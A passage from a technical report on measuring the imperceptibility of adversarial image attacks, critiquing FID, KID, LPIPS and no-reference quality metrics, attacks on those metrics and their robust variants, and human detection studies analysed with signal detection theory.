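Suppose an attack succeeds on 100 of 1,000 photographs, and the evaluator computes FID between those 100 adversarial images and all 1,000 originals. The result would be above zero even if the attack had changed nothing.

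Part of this is sampling error. For a feature with variance 1, the expected squared difference between the mean of 100 randomly chosen images and the mean of all 1,000 is 1/100 − 1/1,000 = 0.009. Summed over 2,048 such features, this is about 18, before adding the covariance term.

Successful images are also not a random sample, since some photographs are easier to attack than others. In the one-feature example, suppose an attack works only on images with a positive x and does not change x. The successful images have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60, so their FID from the full set is 0.79, about three times the FID for the attack that shifted every image by 0.5.

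Both errors largely disappear if the evaluator compares the 100 adversarial images with their own 100 originals. An attack that changes nothing then scores exactly 0, whatever the number of images, and an attack that changes the features only slightly must score low because of the limit described above. To rank two attacks, the evaluator should use the images on which both succeeded, as with average PSNR. An evaluator who has to use the full set should also report the FID between the 100 originals and that set, which shows how much of the score is unrelated to the attack.

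### KID and other feature extractors

Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which avoids the sample-size bias. It needs a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two lists of features are. For lists of length d, the usual choice is

$$k(a, b) = \left(\frac{a \cdot b}{d} + 1\right)^3$$

With features $a_1, \dots, a_n$ from the originals and $b_1, \dots, b_m$ from the adversarial images, KID adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets:

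$$\mathrm{KID} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(a_i, a_j) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(b_i, b_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(a_i, b_j)$$

The first two sums leave out each image's similarity to itself, which makes the estimate unbiased. For independent samples, it is right on average at any sample size, although a single estimate can be too high or even negative. In one test by Bińkowski and colleagues, FID was still large at 2,000 images, when KID was already close to 0.

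KID doesn't assume a normal distribution either, but it discards the pairs just as FID does. For a single feature, multiplying out the kernel shows that KID compares the averages of x, x² and x³ in the two sets. Flipping the sign of every feature in the example above leaves all three averages the same, so KID would also be 0.

Comparing adversarial images with their own originals can pull KID down, because the third sum then includes each image's similarity to its own original, which is usually high. An attack that changed nothing would score slightly below zero. Leaving out those n terms and dividing by n(n − 1) instead of n² removes the problem.

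An earlier comparison cited in *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) found that KID outperformed both FID and Inception Score on GANs. Few people adopted KID, and Chong and Forsyth suspect this is because its estimates vary more from sample to sample. Kernel distances are still in use, and *M3-Score* (2026) evaluates generated radiology images with one that is similar to KID but uses a different kernel.

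Changing the feature extractor is another partial remedy. Inception's features are one linear step away from its class scores, so FID depends heavily on the mix of ImageNet classes in each set. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, selected generated faces so that Inception's top classes came up as often as they did for real photographs. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70, although selecting images doesn't improve any of them. With features from CLIP, which was trained without ImageNet labels, the same selection lowered the distance only from 2.76 to 2.74. Keeping only successful attacks in an evaluation also changes the class mix, and this should affect CLIP features less. DINOv2, which learned without labels, is another option. Distances from different extractors are on different scales, so a score of 2.76 with CLIP can't be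 compared with 5.30 with Inception.

Even with better features, distance doesn't measure naturalness. *Anomaly Score* (Hwang, Lee and Lee, 2023) describes two hypothetical real photographs whose features are a certain distance apart. Adding noise to one of them can move its features by the same distance, but only the noisy picture looks unnatural. An attack may also fool the feature extractor itself, and Alfarra and colleagues manipulated both FID and Inception Score this way.

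### When FID is worth reporting

FID helps find a change that many images share. In the one-feature table, the common shift and the random noise have the same mean squared change, so a paired average is the same for both, but the shift has an FID 18 times as high. If an attack gives every picture the same colour cast or smooths every texture the same way, FID may reveal it, provided the extractor responds to that change. This matters to a platform that receives thousands of images from one attacker and could learn to recognise the pattern.

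It would help to report FID with the mean squared feature change for the same pairs. A ratio of FID to this change near 1 suggests the images moved together, while a ratio near 0 means the changes mostly cancelled out across the set.

FID is also one of the few familiar scores that suit images generated from scratch. In *AdvDiffuser*, Chen, Gao and colleagues generated female faces that a gender classifier took for male. As with NatADiff, there were no original images for PSNR or LPIPS to compare them with. The diffusion-based attack fooled the classifier 99.1% of the time with an FID of 8.4, compared with 91.1% and 15.6 for an older GAN-based attack.

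The FID gap is evidence that the diffusion model's faces are, as a group, closer to the real ones in Inception's features. The sample pictures in the paper support this, since some of the GAN's faces have parts that don't fit together. But the FID scores don't measure how many of the new faces would pass for photographs, or whether people would still see them as women's faces.

FID is also an awkward measure for faces because ImageNet has no class for them. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped which parts of generated portraits affected FID most and found that they were mostly outside the face, where Inception detected things like bow ties and seat belts. A distorted mouth could therefore affect FID less than a distorted collar.

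The last argument for FID, that it allows comparison with earlier papers, is weaker than it sounds. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2021) describes research in which small differences in how programs resize images led to very different FID scores. The attacks may not have run under the same conditions either. For example, DiffAttack has an FID of 40.78 on ImageNet in *DASH* and 62.60 in *ObjectAdv* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues). One victim model had adversarial training and the other did not, and the SSIM scores (0.89 and 0.77) suggest that the images were quite different. To compare a new attack with DiffAttack, an evaluator needs to generate and score the DiffAttack images under the same conditions as the new ones.

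### FID figures for altered photographs

Chen, Gao and colleagues also altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In attacks on an undefended model, AdvDiffuser's images had an FID of 20.9, an SSIM of 0.99 and an LPIPS of 0.03. Images from GA-PGD, the better of its two rivals, had 38.8, 0.73 and 0.27. AdvDiffuser did better on all three metrics, so FID adds little to what the paired scores, SSIM and LPIPS, already show.

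An FID of 20.9 is surprisingly high for images with an SSIM of 0.99. Perhaps the comparison set contained other photographs, or perhaps small pixel changes greatly altered Inception's features. Scoring the 1,000 unaltered photographs against the same set would help show which explanation is right, since the FID would be 0 if the set consisted of those same photographs.

In *DASH*, FID ranks two attacks differently from SSIM and LPIPS. Against one defended CIFAR-100 model, CW had the better FID (32.49 to 41.08), but DASH was very slightly better on SSIM (94.43 to 94.38 out of 100) and LPIPS (0.0139 to 0.0153). Both attacks fooled the model every time without further defences, so the different rankings can't be due to the attacks succeeding on different images.

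DASH may have changed its images more uniformly, or its changes may have affected Inception more. The FID figures support the claim that CW's images, as a set, stayed closer to real ones in Inception's features, but not that they look better. The SSIM gap is too small to support the claim that DASH's images look better. Nafi and colleagues chose SSIM over FID to guide their attack, partly because FID is noisy in small batches.

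The attack in *ObjectAdv* alters only the region of the main object. Its FID on 1,000 ImageNet photographs was between 25.63 and 26.79 for three victim models. The paper's most convincing FID result is that letting the attack alter the whole picture raised FID from 26.79 to 39.56. Both versions attacked the same photographs and succeeded almost equally often (99.2% and 99.5%), so most possible distortions of FID are the same for both. This is good evidence that restricting the attack to the object keeps the set of adversarial images closer to real photographs in Inception's features.

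The paper lists FID as a "non-reference" metric, which is misleading because FID always needs a reference set, though not a matching original for each image. Treating FID as a measure of similarity to the original would wrongly rank a rival attack, AdvDiff, above DiffAttack. AdvDiff has a much better FID (43.23 against 62.60), but its images barely resemble the originals, with an SSIM of 0.27 against DiffAttack's 0.77 and a PSNR of 12.84 dB against 22.66 dB. DiffAttack also scores better on HyperIQA and TReS, two true no-reference metrics in the same table.

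Zhao, Liang and colleagues then used quality thresholds to remove unnatural images before counting successes again:

| Attack on ResNet-50 | ASR, all images | ASR with PSNR above 22 dB | ASR with FID below 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff | 98.8% | 1.2% | 85.2% |
| DiffAttack | 96.3% | 54.2% | 42.0% |

The choice of threshold determines which attack ranks first. An FID threshold also has no clear meaning for a single image, which has no covariance. If the formula treats the missing covariance as zero and compares the image's features f with the full set of originals, whose features have mean μ and covariance Σ, it becomes ‖f − μ‖² + Tr(Σ). The lowest scores then go to images whose features are closest to the originals' mean, whether or not they resemble their own originals. If the image is compared only with its own original, the formula becomes the squared distance between their features,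 which is a full-reference metric. The paper doesn't specify either calculation, so readers can't tell what kind of image passed the FID threshold.

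## Checking whether the attack has fooled the scoring network

FID, LPIPS and many no-reference metrics compute their scores with a trained network, and attackers make adversarial images to fool trained networks. Zheng (2023) raised this objection to FID in *Latent Magic*. If an attacker crafts images against Inception, the network that supplies FID's features, the attack shifts those features, and FID no longer reflects how different the images look.

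Zheng argues this without measuring it. The paper reports no FID scores, and none of its victim models (ConvNeXt, FocalNet, ResNet-101 and ViT) is Inception. The objection also applies to LPIPS, because its backbone is a classifier too. Zheng extends the objection to LPIPS for a different reason, that it compares the distributions of two sets of images, which is wrong because LPIPS compares one image with another.

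In the case Zheng describes, the features have to move. Inception computes its score for class k as $z_k = w_k \cdot f + b_k$, where f is the list of features that FID uses and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are learned weights. If class a leads class b by a margin m, an attack that makes Inception answer b has to overturn that lead, which requires

$$\|f - f'\| \geq \frac{m}{\|w_a - w_b\|}$$

With a lead of 10 and a weight difference of length 2, the features must move by at least 5. This minimum doesn't apply when the attack targets a different network. FID can miss part of the movement because it ignores which adversarial image came from which original.

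In *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024), researchers trained a diffusion model on handwritten digits after replacing some of them with attacked copies. They then computed a Fréchet distance for each digit class using features from the same classifier that the attacks had targeted, so they were not surprised that the features differed. Scoring the same digits with a second classifier that the attacks had not targeted would show how much of the distance came from the choice of classifier.

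If an attack fools the scoring network by pushing the images' features away from the reference features, the images score worse than they look. They can also score better than they look if the attacker optimises the score itself.

### Attacks aimed at FID and Inception Score

Alfarra and colleagues produced both kinds of error on purpose. They set four objectives and ran 100 optimisation steps for each:

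- To lower the Inception Score of real photographs, they altered each one so that Inception became unsure of its class.
- To raise the FID of real photographs, they pushed the features of each one as far as possible from their starting point.
- To raise the Inception Score of noise, they started from random pixels, picked a class at random and adjusted the pixels until Inception assigned that class with confidence.
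- To lower the FID of noise, they started from random pixels and matched the features of a real photograph.

In symbols, with f for the features, $x_r$ for a real photograph and ε for the pixel limit, the two FID objectives are

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \|f(x_r) - f(x_r + \delta)\|_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{x} \|f(x) - f(x_r)\|_2$$

| Images | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet |
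|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 11.54 | 0 | 250.74 | 0 |
| Photographs changed by at most 0.005 | 2.62 | 142.45 | 3.08 | 3,013.33 |
| Photographs changed by at most 0.01 | 2.50 | 473.19 | 2.88 | 7,929.01 |
| Optimised noise | 94.87 | 9.94 | 136.82 | 1.05 |

The limits are on a scale of 0 to 1, so 0.01 is about 2.5 of 255 levels, which few people would notice. Yet the resulting FID on ImageNet is more than 100 times DiffAttack's score in *ObjectAdv*. FID cannot exceed the mean squared feature change, so the root-mean-square feature change must be at least 89.

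The noise images show that a low FID doesn't prove quality. They score 1.05 against ImageNet, although Guo and colleagues, for example, write that lower FID scores indicate greater perceptual similarity. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' explanation is that Inception learned to tell ImageNet classes apart, so its features can miss anything that doesn't help with that task. The noise images of CIFAR-10 size also had an Inception Score eight times that of real CIFAR-10 photographs. The real photographs show only ten kinds of object, while the researchers drew the classes for the noise from Inception's full list.

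These pictures look random, but each took 100 steps of optimisation to make, so the results don't mean that ordinary random noise gets a good FID.

Alfarra and colleagues also attacked FID through StyleGANv2, a face generator, by altering the random code from which it generates each face. FID worsened from 2.65 to 31.68, but many of the faces also acquired visible defects, so part of the rise reflected a real loss of quality. In another test, they restricted the generator to more typical faces, which had fewer defects, but FID still worsened from 2.65 to 21.81. They count this as a failure of FID, which seems a bit harsh because typical faces are also less varied, and FID is supposed to penalise a loss of variety.

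### What ordinary classifier attacks do to FID

All of these attacks targeted the metric. An ordinary attack only has to make the victim model produce a wrong output, and the victim is usually not Inception. Researchers have to measure whether such an attack also displaces FID's features.

*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tests nine attacks on a ResNet-20 classifier for CIFAR-10 and uses Inception-v3 to compute FID between the clean and altered images. Nearly every attempt succeeded. The last column, which is not in the paper, divides FID by the L2 size of the change.

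| Attack | L2 | FID | FID / L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.85 | 14.85 | 17 |
| PGD | 1.28 | 27.86 | 22 |
| MIM | 1.90 | 26.00 | 14 |
| AutoAttack | 1.91 | 34.93 | 18 |
| AdvDrop | 0.90 | 16.34 | 18 |
| CW | 0.39 | 8.23 | 21 |
| PerC-AL | 0.86 | 9.58 | 11 |
| SSA | 0.29 | 5.73 | 20 |
| SSAH | 0.26 | 5.03 | 19 |

The ratio stays between 11 and 22, so FID mostly followed the size of the change. A limit of 0.01 allows an L2 of at most 0.55 on a CIFAR-10 image, so the metric attack by Alfarra and colleagues reached a ratio of at least 850, about 40 times the highest ratio in the table. The two papers may have used different FID programs, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

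SSA pushes the victim's internal representation of the image away from that of the original, much as the metric attack did to Inception. But its ratio is ordinary, which suggests that shifting ResNet-20's features shifted Inception's little more than usual.

The CIFAR-100 results also suggest that FID depends on the amount and texture of the noise each attack produces, and not much on the particular victim. The victim there was a separately trained ResNet-20, yet PGD scored 27.74 and MIM 26.04, almost the same as in the table.

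Luo and colleagues did not include random noise of equal size for comparison, so some of the FID could still come from the adversarial direction of the changes. The stated limit of 8 levels allows an L2 of at most 1.74 on images this small. Their L2 figures for MIM and AutoAttack are slightly larger, so the actual limit may have been a little higher.

A direct test of Zheng's example needs attacks computed on Inception itself. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared transfer attacks from several surrogates. One surrogate appears to have been Inception-v3, because that network's accuracy fell to almost zero when it was the victim. Images from the momentum attack MI-FGSM had an FID of 80.5 with this surrogate and between 72.8 and 84.5 with five others. If attacking Inception raised FID more than attacking other networks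 does, 80.5 should be above that range, but it falls within it.

This suggests that a shared architecture alone doesn't severely distort FID. It doesn't refute Zheng, because more than one set of Inception-v3 weights is in circulation, and the surrogate and the FID program may have used different ones. For ordinary attacks, the problem Zheng describes looks real in principle but modest in the few existing measurements.

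### R-FID

Alfarra and colleagues also tried to repair FID by adversarially training Inception on ImageNet and computing FID from the new network's features. They call the result R-FID. They trained two versions of the network, and the figures below come from the one trained against larger perturbations, which resisted attack better.

| Change to ImageNet photographs | R-FID |
|---|---|
| Attack on R-FID, at most 0.01 | 4.5 |
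| Attack on R-FID, at most 0.02 | 92.1 |
| Attack on R-FID, at most 0.03 | 264.6 |
| Attack on R-FID, at most 0.08 | 960.7 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 16.65 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.4 | 198.3 |
| Light blur | 15.54 |
| Heavy blur | 89.11 |

At a limit of 0.01, the attack that raised FID to 7,929 raised R-FID to only 4.5, even though the attacker had full access to the new network. Optimised noise had an R-FID of 340, so it no longer passed for photographs. R-FID also rose steadily as the researchers added more noise or blur, so the new network was still sensitive to such changes.

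But Alfarra and colleagues report attacks and random noise separately, and comparing the two is less reassuring. If both use the same pixel scale, a deliberate change of at most 0.02 scores more than five times as high as random noise of 0.1, even though the noise is at least five times as large. At 0.03, roughly the common limit of 8 levels, the attack scores higher than random noise of 0.4, which would ruin a photograph. So a determined attacker can still fool R-FID at the pixel limits papers normally use.

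R-FID scores are also on a different scale. The faces from StyleGANv2 scored 2.65 on FID and 113.8 on R-FID, while two halves of the real face collection scored 0.006. Alfarra and colleagues take this as a sign that R-FID separates generated faces from real ones more clearly. It could equally mean that R-FID responds strongly to differences people can't see, and they did not check this with people. They acknowledge that they replaced only the network, not the statistical formula, and that measuring visual quality directly remains an open problem.

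### Attacks on LPIPS

An attack on LPIPS can work on one pair of images at a time. *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) showed that LPIPS can be made to score similar images as different and different images as similar.

One test measured the LPIPS distance between a photograph and a slightly noisy copy of it, then searched within that LPIPS distance of the photograph for the image closest in L2 to a completely different picture. Over 30 photographs, with VGG as the backbone, the resulting images were on average 16 times as far from the original as the noisy copy was. Some looked very different from the original.

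The other test kept the L2 change small and raised LPIPS as much as possible. The altered photographs still looked very similar to the originals, but their LPIPS distance from the originals was about three times the average distance between two different photographs in the collection.

Ghildyal and Liu extended this to many metrics. They used triplets in which every viewer had agreed on which of two distorted patches was closer to the original. They perturbed the closer patch until the metric ranked it as the farther one. The table counts only cases where the metric initially agreed with people. PGD could change each pixel value by up to about 4 of 255 levels. For the last column, they attacked the AlexNet version of LPIPS and scored the resulting images with the other metrics.

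| Metric | Rankings flipped by PGD | Flipped by changing one pixel | Flipped by images made against LPIPS (AlexNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 24% | 43% | 8% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% | 21% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 100% | 31% | 9% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78% | 82% | – |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 88% | 66% | 35% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% | 24% |

No metric is safe, and their order of robustness depends on the attack. DISTS withstood PGD best, but changing a single pixel flipped two thirds of its rankings, though the patches were only 64 by 64 pixels. The researchers judged that people would not notice the changes, based on small pixel errors and their own visual check, but they did not ask the viewers again.

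The last column matters most to an evaluator who wants to check one metric against another. Images made to fool one LPIPS backbone flipped 35% of the rankings from another, so switching from AlexNet to VGG is a poor check. PGD flipped all of the rankings from WaDIQaM-FR, a metric with its own trained network, when it targeted that metric directly, but images made to fool LPIPS flipped only 9% of them. A metric that is easy to fool directly can therefore still serve as a check if nobody optimised the images against it.

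### E-LPIPS and R-LPIPS

Kettunen and colleagues' defence, E-LPIPS, applies the same random shift, flip, colour change and shrinking to both images, computes a modified LPIPS, and averages the results over many random draws. They recommend at least 300 draws when precision matters. In the test with the different target picture, the distance fell from 16 times the noisy copy's distance to 3 times. Agreement with people's choices was 69.2%, between the two LPIPS versions they compared (68.7% and 70.1%).

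Random transformations had not been enough to protect classifiers. Kettunen and colleagues suggest that LPIPS is harder to attack because the attacker has to alter activations throughout the network, whereas a classifier fails as soon as its output changes. If they are right, there is also reason to expect ordinary classifier attacks to disturb LPIPS less than attacks designed for it do.

However, E-LPIPS did worse than undefended LPIPS with VGG when Ghildyal and Liu tested an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. Images made this way to fool LPIPS with AlexNet flipped 21% of E-LPIPS's rankings but only 6% of those from LPIPS with VGG.

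Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, tried adversarial training instead. With pixel changes of at most 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, they pushed nearly all the photographs in a validation set of 100 ImageNet classes above an LPIPS of 0.5, a level they treat as visible. They call the changes nearly imperceptible, which is doubtful because 0.05 is almost 13 levels, and most viewers in Redgrave and Czajka's bird experiment could spot a change of 8.

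R-LPIPS learns its channel weights from patches that include adversarial perturbations. It gives the same photographs much lower distances and loses less accuracy under attack. When the attack changed one of the two patches by up to 8 levels, agreement with people on patches distorted by image-processing networks fell from 83.5% to 70.0% for LPIPS and from 83.0% to 75.2% for R-LPIPS. For distortions from colourising programs, however, R-LPIPS ended up slightly lower than LPIPS (58.0% against 58.7%, where guessing would give about 50%).

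Because R-LPIPS gives small perturbations lower scores, an LPIPS threshold can't be reused for it. Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked defended CIFAR-10 classifiers with a limit of 0.5 on either LPIPS or R-LPIPS. In one comparison, the classifier's accuracy was 26.6% under the LPIPS limit and 4.3% under the R-LPIPS limit. They conclude that R-LPIPS leads to stronger attacks, but the 0.5 limit may simply have allowed larger changes under R-LPIPS.

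### When the attack has already minimised LPIPS

Some attacks keep LPIPS low as part of their objective, and their papers then report a low LPIPS as evidence that people won't notice the change. This is weak evidence, because the optimization tends to select changes that are more visible than their LPIPS suggests.

Suppose an attacker has 100 perturbations that all fool the victim and are equally visible. Their LPIPS scores average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.02 that comes entirely from error in the metric. If the attacker keeps the perturbation with the lowest score, the reported LPIPS will be about 0.05, even though the image looks no better than the other 99. Gradient-based attacks search far more thoroughly than this.

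Kettunen and colleagues measured how much room LPIPS leaves for such a search. Near the original, the LPIPS of a small change v is approximately

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x + v) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^{T} H v$$

where the matrix H describes how sensitive LPIPS is in each direction. Along a direction with sensitivity λ, a change of a given size scores in proportion to λ, so the size needed to reach a given score is proportional to 1/√λ. Averaged over ten images, the ratio between the greatest and least sensitivity was about 112 million. The square root of that is roughly 10,600, so a change in the least sensitive direction could be about 10,600 times as large as one in the most sensitive direction and have the same LPIPS. For E-LPIPS the corresponding figure was 160. These are the extremes, and the approximation holds only for small changes, but an optimiser goes looking for directions of just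 this kind.

Minimising LPIPS can still be a good way to design an attack, as the comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests. But LPIPS is then less useful as evidence, because the attacker has already used it to choose the image. The same applies to SSIM in *DASH*, where it guides the attack.

*IDATA* (2026), a recent diffusion-based attack, shows why readers need to check an attack's objective first. The paper claims superior visual quality, citing the lowest LPIPS in every setting on a collection of bird photographs and the best FID for every surrogate on one of car photographs. But the attack includes a "perceptual guidance" term. If that term uses LPIPS or a related network, the bird result mainly confirms that the optimiser worked. The FID result would then be more independent, but it comes from a different collection.

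### No-reference metrics

Attacks can also fool no-reference metrics that have no trained feature extractor, such as BRISQUE, which uses 36 hand-designed features. In *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, Zhang and colleagues tested BRISQUE alongside CORNIA, which learns its features from image patches, and two neural networks, Ma19 and UNIQUE.

The researchers tested whether people could see the alterations instead of assuming that small changes were invisible. For twelve photographs, they generated 32 versions of each attack, with different balances between changing the quality score and staying close to the original. Fifteen people saw each altered image and its starting image for one second each and said whether the two looked different. For each attack, the researchers kept only the versions whose alterations people missed at least 75% of the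 time, then chose the one that changed the quality score most. This gave 192 examples across four quality metrics and four ways of measuring closeness, and all four metrics proved vulnerable.

They also let the attack maximise each quality score with no limit on how much it changed the image. The resulting images had annoying distortions but higher predicted quality. So if an attack uses a no-reference metric in its objective, that metric is useless as evidence of authenticity, for the same reason as with LPIPS.

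An image made to fool one of the four metrics did not fool the others, so a second no-reference metric would have exposed the manipulation. That may be changing. *SEGA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines several metrics to attack one it has no access to, and reports much better transfer than earlier methods on two collections of photographs. It also describes earlier work that found a single pattern that raises a metric's score for most images. Agreement between two no-reference metrics is therefore good protection against fooling one by accident, but weaker protection against someone trying to fool them.

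Researchers are actively working on defences. *FS-IQA* (2025) smooths a metric's internal features to obtain a certificate, a proven bound on how far a small perturbation can move the score. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) seeks robustness through the network's design, and *BiRQA* (2026) also presents a quality metric built to be robust. A certificate is useful to an evaluator because it holds against future attacks too, but only up to a stated perturbation size, and attacks that repaint an image far exceed any such size. It also does not guarantee that the score was right before the attack.

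Ordinary adversarial images are less likely to have been optimized to fool NIQE or BRISQUE, because few attacks on classifiers include these metrics in their objective.

### A diagnostic for a given set of results

The studies above provide parts of a check, but none gives a full procedure for adversarial images. The combination below is this report's own proposal, and nobody has validated it as a whole.

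Checking for overlap requires a list of the victim, the surrogate, every network or metric in the attack's objective, and the extractor behind each score, including its weights and training data. Overlap is most serious when the attack optimised the metric itself. It is less serious when the extractor has the same weights as the victim or surrogate, and less serious still when it has only the same architecture. Two networks trained on ImageNet may share weaknesses even if their designs differ.

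For a pixel attack, you can score a control of equal size, made by shuffling each perturbation among the pixels, adding it to the original image and saving the file. The norms stay the same, except where values hit black or white, but shuffling also turns smooth patterns into grain, which can itself affect the score. A second control avoids this by adding each image's perturbation to a different photograph of the same size, which keeps the texture but means the perturbation is no longer tailored to the image. The victim's error rate on either control should be close to its error rate on clean images. If it isn't, the perturbation works on many images and the control has failed.

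For an attack that alters a latent code, add random noise of equal size to the code and decode it with the same network.

If the attack and its controls get similar scores, the size and texture of the change explain the result. If the scores differ a lot, either the attack has fooled the scorer or it has placed its changes where people notice them more (or less). The control scores can't show which, so the next step is needed.

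One check is to **rescore the images with other extractors**, including one unrelated to the networks on the list and one with robust training. For FID, these could be DINOv2 and the network behind R-FID. For LPIPS, they could be DISTS and R-LPIPS, plus SSIM, which needs no network. DISTS uses VGG, so it is not unrelated if VGG was the victim or the backbone that the attack optimised.

A comparison of extractors should use the order of the attacks under each one, not the raw values, and include only originals on which every attack succeeded. Recomputing the ranking on random resamples of those originals shows whether a change in order is more than chance.

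In the invented results below, attack A used Inception as its surrogate, and B and C used other networks.

| Attack | FID | FID of shuffled control | Distance with DINOv2 | R-FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 12 | 150 | 8 |
| B | 40 | 35 | 420 | 25 |
| C | 25 | 22 | 260 | 15 |

A ranks last by FID, but its FID is five times that of its control, and it ranks first with both other extractors. Most likely, A displaced Inception's features, as in Zheng's example, and its images are better than its FID implies. C scores better than B in every column, and both score close to their controls, so that comparison seems reliable.

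An attack that minimised LPIPS would show the opposite pattern. It would rank first on LPIPS, but if the advantage came from blind spots in the metric, it would rank lower on DISTS, R-LPIPS and SSIM. The paper should then report all the scores and make no claim about visual quality until people have compared the images.

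## Testing stealth with people and with detectors

The share of people who notice an alteration depends on what else they can see. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu and colleagues tested the same attacks under three viewing conditions, and the average detection rate ranged from 62.2% to 75.9%. Participants also flagged unaltered images, and did so more than four times as often in one condition as in another. A detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing the viewing condition and the false alarm rate.

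### Three viewing conditions

Liu and colleagues ran 20 attacks on six image collections. Ten make adversarial images, and the other ten are backdoor attacks like the Instagram filter. Over six weeks, computer science students at three institutions returned 1,526 questionnaires of about 20 images or pairs each, for a total of 30,369 answers.

Each condition represents a different inspector. The owner of a training set may still have the originals. Someone who knows the collection has seen other clean images from it, but not the original of the image being inspected. Someone who has downloaded a ready-made model may have nothing to compare with.

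| What participants saw | Questionnaires | Altered images detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image beside its original | 504 | 75.9% | 5.2% |
| The image alone, after three clean ones from the same collection | 512 | 62.2% | 12.5% |
| The image alone | 510 | 67.9% | 23.7% |

The false alarms in the first row come from pairs that were in fact two copies of the same image.

The averages cover very different attacks. When participants could see the original alongside, they noticed CW's images only 23.3% of the time and those of WaNet, a backdoor attack that slightly warps the picture, 28.5% of the time. They noticed two of the patch attacks almost 99% of the time. Without the original, the average detection rate for patch attacks fell only from 92.7% to 89.0%, while the rate for attacks that change the look of the whole picture fell from 72.9% to roughly 50%. The Instagram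 filter is the extreme case, since most viewers missed it without the original.

The researchers first planned to recruit through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They paid for 200 questionnaires and added two pairs of identical images and two pairs of completely different ones to each. Workers marked about half the pairs of each kind as different, so they were probably clicking at random. Without those extra pairs, the researchers could have mistaken the responses for valid data, and a detection rate near 50% would have made most of the attacks look stealthier than they did to the students.

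### Readier suspicion or better eyesight?

Participants detected 67.9% of altered images without reference images but only 62.2% with three, which is odd because the references gave them more information. Liu and colleagues observed that people without references flag images more readily. They still took the higher rate as evidence against the common claim that adversarial images easily go unnoticed by viewers who don't know the data.

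Signal detection theory offers a way to check this. Suppose every image arouses some amount of suspicion, which varies from image to image along a bell curve, and that the curve for altered images sits higher than the one for clean images. A viewer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and the criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If H is the share of altered images that people flag and F the share of clean ones, then

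$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that people can't tell the two kinds of image apart. A lower c means that they flag more readily.

| Condition | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three clean images for reference | 0.31 | −1.15 | 1.46 | 0.42 |
| No reference | 0.46 | −0.72 | 1.18 | 0.13 |

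So people without references were worse at telling altered images from clean ones, and their detection rate rose only because they flagged more images of both kinds. If their false alarm rate had been 12.5%, they would have caught about 51% of the altered images at their sensitivity of 1.18, 11 points fewer than the participants with references.

This calculation is rough because it assumes that both curves have the same width and pools all attacks, collections and participants. A cruder check, which doesn't need the curves, averages the share of altered images flagged and the share of clean images accepted. The average is 74.9% with references and 72.1% without, which supports the same conclusion.

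The difference matters more for a single subtle attack such as WaNet, whose detection rate almost doubled between the two conditions, from 17.8% to 32.6%. But its d′, calculated with the overall false-alarm rates, rose only from 0.23 to 0.27, so people were barely better at spotting the warp.

It would be better still to compare the detection rate with the false-alarm rate on clean images from the same collection. With references, participants flagged 30.3% of clean MNIST-M digits, but fewer than 5.5% of clean ImageNet photographs in every condition. A detection rate of 30% would therefore be no better than guessing on MNIST-M, but a clear sign of visible changes on ImageNet.

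Familiarity with the topic can also shift the threshold. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues asked 127 people to rate how altered various images looked (*How stealthy is stealthy?*, 2025). Participants who had never heard of adversarial examples rated all the images as more altered, including the untouched ones, but both groups ranked the attacks in the same order. Rankings of attacks may therefore vary less between audiences than detection rates do.

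### Small studies in attack papers

Some attack papers include a small test with people, and the test's design can decide the result. *IAP* (2025), which presents an attack that hides its changes in a small patch, showed 28 people with a machine-learning background 20 pairs of images, each with one clean and one adversarial image. They identified the adversarial image in 4.2% of the pairs from the new attack, compared with 94.5% for another attack, MPGD.

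That is a big difference, but participants could also answer that both images looked clean, and someone with a faint hunch will probably choose that answer. If participants had to pick one image from each pair, faint hunches would affect the score, and a score near 50% would be a clear sign that they couldn't tell which image had the patch. The 4.2% is good evidence that few people notice the patch with confidence, but weaker evidence that it is invisible.

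*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tests whether people can spot images altered by an attack called M-Attack-V2, using 25 altered and 25 clean images. Participants flagged 42% of the altered images when each pixel could change by up to 16 levels, and 27.4% when the limit was 8. They also made more mistakes on the clean images at the lower limit, so the fall in the detection rate understates how much harder the task became.

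The 27.4% is hard to compare with the noise-based attacks in *Hide and Seek*, which averaged 49.4% with reference images. Those attacks mostly used the same limit of 8, but the two groups of participants saw different pictures and may have had quite different thresholds.

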